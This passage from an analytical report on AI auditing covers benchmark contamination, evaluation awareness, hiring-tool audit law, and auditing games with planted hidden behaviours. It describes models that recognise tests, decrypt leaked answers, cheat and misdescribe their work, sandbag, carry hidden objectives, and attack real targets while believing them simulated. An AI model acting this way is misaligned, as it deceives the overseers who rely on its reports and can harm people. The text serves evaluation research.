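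The enclave in Attestable Audits also releases a single result. The Gemini pilot was more open in this respect because AVERI's staff read the replies. They could have noticed if Gemini had kept recommending one brand of painkiller, but to find out what triggered this behavior, they would have had to write a second test and get Google to approve it.

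## Observation: what fixed tests have missed in use

An enclave can keep test questions secret, but most public benchmarks have no such protection. Copies of their questions spread across the web and end up in the training data of later models, which can then answer partly from memory. This is called contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a test without using its actual questions, for instance by training it on thousands of similar ones. In both cases the score rises more than the model's ability does.

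### Questions the model has already seen

Researchers can measure contamination by writing fresh questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about 1,000 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation was part of the cause.

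*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) found a bigger difference on a benchmark of faults in open-source software. The researchers showed models only the written description of a fault and asked which file contained it, something a programmer could rarely know without seeing the code. The best result was 76 per cent on the benchmark's faults and 53 per cent on faults from projects outside it. The gap shows that the models were familiar with the benchmark's projects, but those projects are very popular, so the models may have learned about them from sources other than the benchmark. The gap also does not measure how much lower the models would score at repairing unfamiliar programs.

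A developer can inflate a score, even if no test questions have leaked, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on rival replies, before it released Llama 4. If 27 models each had a true accuracy of 70 per cent and each answered its own random set of 500 questions, the best score would average about 74 per cent through luck alone.

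Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The benchmark's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a model could come across them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score could therefore be contaminated even if the developer had kept every question out of the training data.

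### What an average hides

A test with fresh questions can still mislead if readers look only at the average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, with no mistakes in the 16 answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

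The researchers estimated the strict score from six tries at each question. If a model got five of the six right, only five of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no mistake, so its score for that question is one third. They multiplied the four scores in each family and averaged the products over all families.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct: mathematics and following rules | All 16 correct: vision |
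|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |

Any measure that requires 16 correct answers in a row will produce lower scores, so the drop alone is not surprising. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it got right only on some tries. A company that runs each question once cannot tell these two problems apart, although a user can overcome the second by asking again.

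The weak spots were mostly in vision. An AI judge attributed 73 per cent of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, often a miscount or a misjudged position. A second AI judge agreed on the cause in 84 per cent of cases. More reasoning hardly reduced these errors. When the researchers switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematics and following rules, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision.

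Individual human testers, working without calculators or other aids, got 91 per cent of the original questions right, and nobody measured how they would do over 16 answers. The results therefore do not show that people are more reliable than the best models. However, they show that a single average can hide a difference that would matter to a buyer. For example, someone who wanted a model to read gauges in photographs would learn little from Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 92.5 per cent.

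When a model failed one question in a family, it was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family, it usually missed just one question. An adaptive auditor who followed up a failure with close rewordings would therefore often conclude that the failure was a fluke, even though the model was weak at counting objects in general. It would be better to try other pictures that call for the same skill.

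### From discovered failures to fixed questions

Humanity's First Exam is a fixed test, but its questions came out of open-ended exploration. The researchers started with social media posts in which people showed new models making elementary mistakes. They sorted these and other examples into 23 skills, such as reading text in pictures, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that also produced a failure in a panel of seven models.

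This left 315 families of five questions. Four people answered each original question, and the researchers dropped the 64 families where fewer than three got it right. They dropped another 115 after finding ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task, then cut one variant from each of the remaining 136. More than half of the families that had made a model fail were therefore unsuitable for a fixed test, which suggests that an auditor's findings need checking before they are used as a benchmark.

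The conversion was still worthwhile, because questions that one model gets wrong are often ones that other models get wrong too. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total. Nobody would have guessed from the wording which of the four was hard, but once somebody has found such a question, any auditor can put it to a new model in seconds.

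A test built from questions that models have failed is biased in a way that a random sample is not. If five models each got a question right 95 per cent of the time, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in 20 tries between them, so a question could qualify through bad luck. Kelly and colleagues accept that their set measures reliability on questions chosen to expose blind spots, not on everyday requests. A model that fails 3 per cent of these questions may fail far less often in ordinary use, or fail on different questions.

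Such a set also ages quickly, because its makers choose questions that the models of the day get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier and much harder test of expert knowledge, excluded any question that the leading models could answer. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026) reports first scores, from early 2025, of 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4 per cent by the time Live Science published *Acing this new AI exam*. Much of that rise was probably real progress, but some could have come from contamination, because the exam's makers had published 2,500 of the questions. They kept a private set to check for this.

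Kelly and colleagues took the same precaution, publishing 112 of their questions and keeping the other 432 private. Scores on the public questions closely track those on the whole set (rank correlation 0.97). If a future model does unusually well on the public questions compared with the private ones, the most likely explanation will be contamination. They also want to refresh the test continually, because users will come to take today's hard tasks for granted. New questions make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, a problem that exam boards solve by reusing some questions from year to year.

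### Models that suspect a test

Even fresh, well-chosen questions give the wrong answer if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96 per cent of runs of an alignment test, which looks for harmful or deceptive conduct, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

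This measures how often a model suspects a test, not whether it behaves differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate things to measure. A model could wonder whether it is being tested in 96 per cent of runs without changing its behaviour in any of them. It might also wonder just as often in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes this point about suspicion that arises from the task itself. If users set the same tasks, they will trigger the same suspicion, so the test will still represent their experience.

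Comparing the suspicious runs with the others is a poor way to find out whether suspicion affects behaviour. If the model mentions a test in 96 per cent of runs, only 40 runs in 1,000 would contain no mention of one. If the model misbehaved in two of those 40, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of misbehaviour would run from under 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The 40 runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios or less opportunity for harm. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an experimenter has to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and hold everything else constant.

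Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing test awareness from models increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In those cases, a safety test would make the model look better than it is. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that biased answers became much less common when the prompt included a note about an evaluation. It takes this as evidence that the models had not already been assuming a test, because if they had, the note would have changed nothing. That inference seems too quick, because the note could also have turned a weak suspicion into a firm belief.

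A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that a new model can respond much more strongly than its predecessor to being told it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

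The same post gives an example of what a score can miss. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a set of such tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and in most of the tasks it hardly cheated. Based on the model's description of its work, peralice at first thought the grader was mistaken even in the few cases it had marked as cheating. On a closer reading, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

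OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent working on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

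So auditors cannot apply a standard correction to test scores. Even a shift that looks safe can be a problem. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models they were being evaluated made them distort information less and take fewer risky paths, but also produced a small shift towards deliberate underperformance.

Auditors also can't rely on models to say when they might be in a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open models and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to a test of honesty contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and a probe can pick up differences in style between benchmark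 questions and real conversations that have no effect on the model's behaviour. But when the researchers pushed the activations of four models in the direction the probe had found, some of those models mentioned tests more often, so the signal has at least some influence on what they write.

Anthropic uses interpretability tools to check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that internal signs of test awareness were connected to something the model did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust a safety score for an effect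 of unknown size.

An incident at AISI shows that a model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, during an evaluation of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people unconnected with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

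Building a test from real use can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. The prompts contain fewer signs of a test because users wrote them for their own purposes. Each kind of prompt also appears about as often as it does in real use, which addresses Srivastava's problem of triggers that are rare in tests but common among users. But only someone with access to the company's logs can run such a test, and it will miss any use that people take up only after the new model comes out.

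### A hiring test prescribed by law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a fixed test. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city have needed an independent audit of the tool that is no more than a year old. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules prescribe the calculation, which compares groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

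To calculate a group's impact ratio for a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides the share of that group the tool selects by the share for the most selected group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 160 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

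US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 specifies how to measure the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and comply with this law, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The ratio can also miss the problem it is supposed to measure. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers who use the same tool. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women at the first, and 30 men and 50 women at the second. The pooled ratio is 1, but each employer's ratio is 0.6. A tool that chose people at random would also score close to 1 in a large sample, because the ratio does not measure whether the tool picks suitable candidates. The law also does not require any figures for age or disability,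 so a tool could reject everyone over 50 without affecting the published results.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that auditors had difficulty getting the data they needed and that the law did not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor.

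The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Candidates usually can't tell that a tool rejected them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many tools discriminate.

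Most of these failures came from the law's scope and enforcement, and a better statistic would not have fixed them. Open-ended access would not have helped either at the hundreds of employers that never hired an auditor.

### What fixed tests do well

Fixed questions are better for detecting small changes in a system. Suppose a company updates a chatbot, and its score on 1,000 questions falls from 90 to 88 per cent. If the old and new versions had answered different random questions, the drop could easily be due to chance, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 15 per cent of the time. But if both answered the same questions, the company can look at those on which they differ. If the new version got 40 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 20 the other way round, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The company can also read the 40 questions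 to see what went wrong.

Running the same questions before and after an update catches regressions, which are faults that the update introduces into something that used to work. The switch in Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, for example, could cause one. A company might make such a switch to save money, and users who asked the model to describe pictures would hardly notice, but anyone who reran the same mathematics questions would see the difference at once.

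A fixed list also lets people check each other's work. If two laboratories run the same questions on the same model and get different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or received a different version. Two exploratory audits that reach different conclusions, however, may both be right about the parts of the system they examined.

Fixed tests also protect developers against an auditor who keeps searching until something looks bad. If she compares a sound model's results across 40 independent groups of users, and counts any difference that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, she has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The betting method of Zhou and colleagues is one safeguard. A simpler one is to let her search freely, write down the fault she thinks she has found, and then test for it with a fixed set of new questions.

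## Controlled experiments: the same audit with different access

Nobody knows how many faults were in the systems that have been audited with fixed tests, so those audits can't show what an auditor with more freedom would have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to misbehave in one particular way and give it to auditors who don't know what that is. Some auditors can only chat with the model, while others can also read its internals or search its training data. The researchers then count how often auditors with each kind of access identify the fault. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

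### Human teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published an influential experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and trained it to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026), but the team with only API access did not. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), part of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that researchers then try to label in plain words.

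The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access, but one API team's failure is very little evidence. If access made no difference and one team in four was bound to fail, there was a 25 per cent chance that it would be the API team. The comparison also mixes access to the weights with access to the training data. Goyal and colleagues describe a successful team as having both, and a team that can search the training data may find the fault there without looking inside the model.

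Auditors did much worse in a later game with five models, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the models secretly underperformed on some capability tests and three did not. The people who built the models could also add odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed and wrongly flagging the other three, so they would have done better by clearing all five. A further 80 person-hours, with permission to retrain the models, raised their score to two out of five.

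The probes flagged a guilty model, but they also flagged the double negatives, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust. This game, too, had only one team of auditors, so we can't reliably estimate a success rate from it. But unlike the earlier game, it included innocent models built to look suspicious, which tested whether auditors accuse sound models.

### Replacing the team with an AI agent

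People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues had agents audit the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models for agents to investigate, all based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others are narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There are four models for each behaviour, because a model learned it from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received one of two kinds of training against confessing.

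The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat freely with the target, choosing each message based on the last reply. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each target model, so each row of this table with a single figure is based on 896 runs.

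| What the investigator had in addition to free chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of three special ways of prompting, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
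| Transcripts from 106 preset starting instructions | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three special prompting methods were no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to think of each prompt itself. They became the best tools in the study once a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Varying the prompts seems to have mattered more than using any particular method, and the investigator did not vary them enough on its own.

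One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Free chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from other companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users were a clue to the trigger, and Srivastava's worst cases assume that the auditor gets no clues of this kind.

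These black-box methods need control over the exact text that goes into the model, which a chat window doesn't give, so an auditor with an ordinary customer's account would probably do no better than the 35.5 per cent for free chat.

White-box tools helped on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools averaged a 46.9 per cent success rate, compared with 40.2 per cent for free chat. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Even in the most favourable group, they did far worse than the plain-text method, which succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because a model trained on documents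 about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a piece of text. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat free chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some of the failures were due to the investigator rather than its tools. One model, when it could not solve a programming problem, wrote code that returned the tests' expected answers. The sparse autoencoder listed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator never used the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model to write prompts. Models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 were available by the end of 2026, and they might use the same tools more effectively.

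The scoring was also generous, since an audit could succeed even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. Every model in the set had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often the same agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

### Preset starting points and free questions

The row for preset instructions is the closest available comparison between questions fixed in advance and questions chosen during the audit. The transcripts came from Petri, an auditing agent that Anthropic released in 2025. Petri takes a written instruction describing a scenario and turns it into a conversation with the target model. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard instructions three times on each model, which gave about 318 conversations of up to 15 turns. An AI judge scored them, and the investigator received the 50 that seemed most concerning or bizarre. The instructions were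 the same for all 56 models and did not change in response to earlier conversations. In free chat, the investigator chose every question itself.

Adding the transcripts reduced the success rate from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, but the effect differed greatly between behaviours. One group of models deferred to users even when the users were wrong. The investigator identified this in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them, perhaps because Petri's long conversations gave the models more opportunities to give in. Another group strongly favoured animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals. For this group, the transcripts cut successes from 60 to 37. These two effects almost cancel out, so the overall loss of about 41 runs came from the other twelve behaviours.

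The comparison is a flawed test of fixed questions. The investigator could still chat freely when it had the transcripts, so the 30.9 per cent score does not come from an audit limited to preset instructions. Petri also fixes only the starting point of each conversation and adapts from there. The standard instructions mostly give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage and were not written to cover traits such as excessive flattery. Choosing the 50 most alarming transcripts would also have filtered out many mild faults.

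After reading the transcript summaries, the investigator also questioned the target only about a third as often as in free chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which it almost never considered otherwise. A list of questions can therefore make an audit worse, even when the auditor is free to explore, if the auditor lets the list determine what to investigate. A better-designed list might have led the investigator to the right ideas.

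A cleaner experiment would use the same agent and the same number of questions in both conditions. In one, the agent would write all its questions before seeing any answers. In the other, it would choose each question after seeing the answer to the last. An agent that can adapt its questions could still fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that neither hand-written prompts nor Petri exposed a narrow planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model favoured, and detection remained low even then.

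### The same queries, with and without a look inside

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and varied only what else the auditor could see. They trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma 2, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car from a description with ten details, such as colour and horsepower. The rule uses between one and four of them. Every auditor received the same ten descriptions, chosen at random, with the model's answers. One AI model inferred the rule from these, and another used that rule to predict the answers to 90 more descriptions.

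The researchers also varied how they trained models to respond when an auditor asked for an explanation. They trained some to explain their rule honestly and some to describe a false rule, and gave others no training in explanation.

| What the auditor had in addition to the ten answers | No training in explanation | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
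| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The best method based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model was honest, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internals. When the model was dishonest, only the gradient methods helped, by about three to five percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods measured how much each detail influenced the decision. The other tools mostly picked up which details were in the description, which the auditor could already see. The gradient methods' advantage grew to around ten points when the auditor had three answers to work from instead of ten.

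The experiment also shows how a white-box tool can get credit it doesn't deserve. If the tool's user finds the rule, but the model would have described it honestly on request, then the look inside added nothing. Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a tool can add to the best achievable accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I / 2).

Here, I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier answers and any explanation. A single yes-or-no answer contains at most about 0.69 nats of information. A tool that supplies 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor can already predict every answer, I is zero and no tool can help.

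The queries were random and the same for everyone, so the results concern white-box access in an audit with fixed questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest adaptive querying as the next step, particularly for rules with several conditions, where random queries often miss the informative cases. An auditor who could choose the queries might change one detail of a car at a time and see when the answer changed. That could make gradients less useful, since they provide similar information without the extra queries.

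### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues measured how far extra queries can make up for missing access. They trained small neural networks as the auditor's probes, varying the access, data and computing power, and applied them to three tasks. None of the tasks involved adaptive queries.

The first task was to estimate the fairness gap of 253 small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. The gap runs from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while full access to the internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the model's outputs already contain the information needed to estimate the gap, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

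The second task was to detect substituted answers. To make each substitution, the developer found the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported the model's response to that input instead. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), however many queries it had. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe could also see the model's raw score, and by another 0.06 when it could see the layer nearest the output. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

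That brings the average to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but too low to accuse anyone based on one response. The task also assumes that the developer hands over the genuine internal values for the substituted input. A developer willing to fake an answer might try to fake these too, although making several layers agree would be harder. An attestation or a zero-knowledge proof addresses this kind of substitution more directly, if the developer will provide one.

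The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With only the text of the replies and the model's word probabilities, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. When the probe also had one layer of activations, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. The difference between 0.90 and 0.92 is small, and for Mistral, more transcripts could fully compensate for the missing layers. But a regulator who can't collect thousands of labelled lies would learn much more from a single layer than from a modest number of extra transcripts.

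These scores are for the kind of lie in the training examples, in which a system prompt told the model to deceive the user. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, even with all the layers and the most data. Probes for two of the models did no better than chance on one new kind, answers that the model changed under pressure from a harmful request. Adding more examples of the original kind often made results on the other kinds slightly worse, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

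Casper and colleagues hoped that access to a model's internals would free auditors from having to guess which inputs matter. In lie detection, auditors with this access seem to have to guess which kinds of lie matter instead.

This helps to explain why white-box access looked so valuable to Goyal and colleagues but so disappointing in AuditBench. Their probes learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, so the question was fixed in advance. The AuditBench investigator had no such examples and had to work out what was wrong. A sparse autoencoder can give the investigator a list of relevant features, but the investigator still has to recognise which matter. In these experiments, looking inside a model was most reliable when the auditor already knew what to look for.

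### Planted faults and natural ones

These experiments would be less useful if planted faults were easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily auditors could find the quirk would then come mostly from the planting method.

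The way a model acquired its quirk made a large difference. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With it, an AI investigator found the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in new models that had picked up the quirk by training on the altered models' written output. When the researchers mixed the quirk into a model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards, it was usually among the hardest to find. Most natural faults probably arise in ordinary training, so earlier experiments may have made white-box tools look better than they are.

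Most of the strongest results also required a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, so that the tool could compare the two. Outside auditors often won't have that copy. These models also had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were trivial, so the exact success rates may not apply to deception in a frontier model.

Planting a fault can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from Pando. Learning the hidden rule had damaged the models' other abilities, and they scored 85.7 per cent as high as the unaltered model on the quality of ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues trained the same rules into fresh copies with a gentler method, then tested the logit lens, which shows what words a model would predict from a point partway through its computation. The logit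 lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability, and this recovery accounted for about a quarter of the variation in improvement. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of Pando's negative result.

The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can say in advance which will be larger in a given experiment. Conclusions are safest when they hold for models with faults planted in many ways. On this measure, AuditBench is better than experiments with one kind of training, although it used only two ways of planting the behaviour.

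Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did not plant any behaviour. They ran open models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for behaviour it did not expect. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining a piece of code and said that a function for picking a random number would return values from 2 to 9. The correct range was 2 to 11. The investigator varied the prompt to find out why. Gemma had based its answer on the names of the function's two inputs instead of doing the arithmetic. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies when the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

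This is an open-ended audit with black-box access. The investigator chose what to examine and ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, for one or two dollars. A list of test questions fixed in advance would not have included the effect of naming an input "max".

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test white-box tools. A second AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Giving the agent a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences did not improve its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it did not change when another AI model tried overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

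The likely reason is that a planted fault often leaves something out of place that an auditor can look for. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, its activations may contain that word even though it hasn't appeared in the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For the tool that writes sentences, an AI judge found an explicit statement of the connection for 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

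The test covers only behaviour that the investigator could explain by changing the prompt. White-box tools would be most useful where no such experiment is possible, such as when finding out whether a model was influenced by an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. The agent could also read activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The findings are therefore evidence against using these tools to explain everyday mistakes, but weaker evidence about hidden aims like the one in Marks and colleagues' game, for which researchers have no natural cases with a known answer.

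## Fine-tuning experiments: looking for capabilities a model does not show

Suppose a model scores 27 per cent on a four-choice test of dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not have used it, perhaps on purpose. A developer who assumes the model lacks the knowledge might release it with few safeguards. More questions of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because the model would give the same wrong answers either way.

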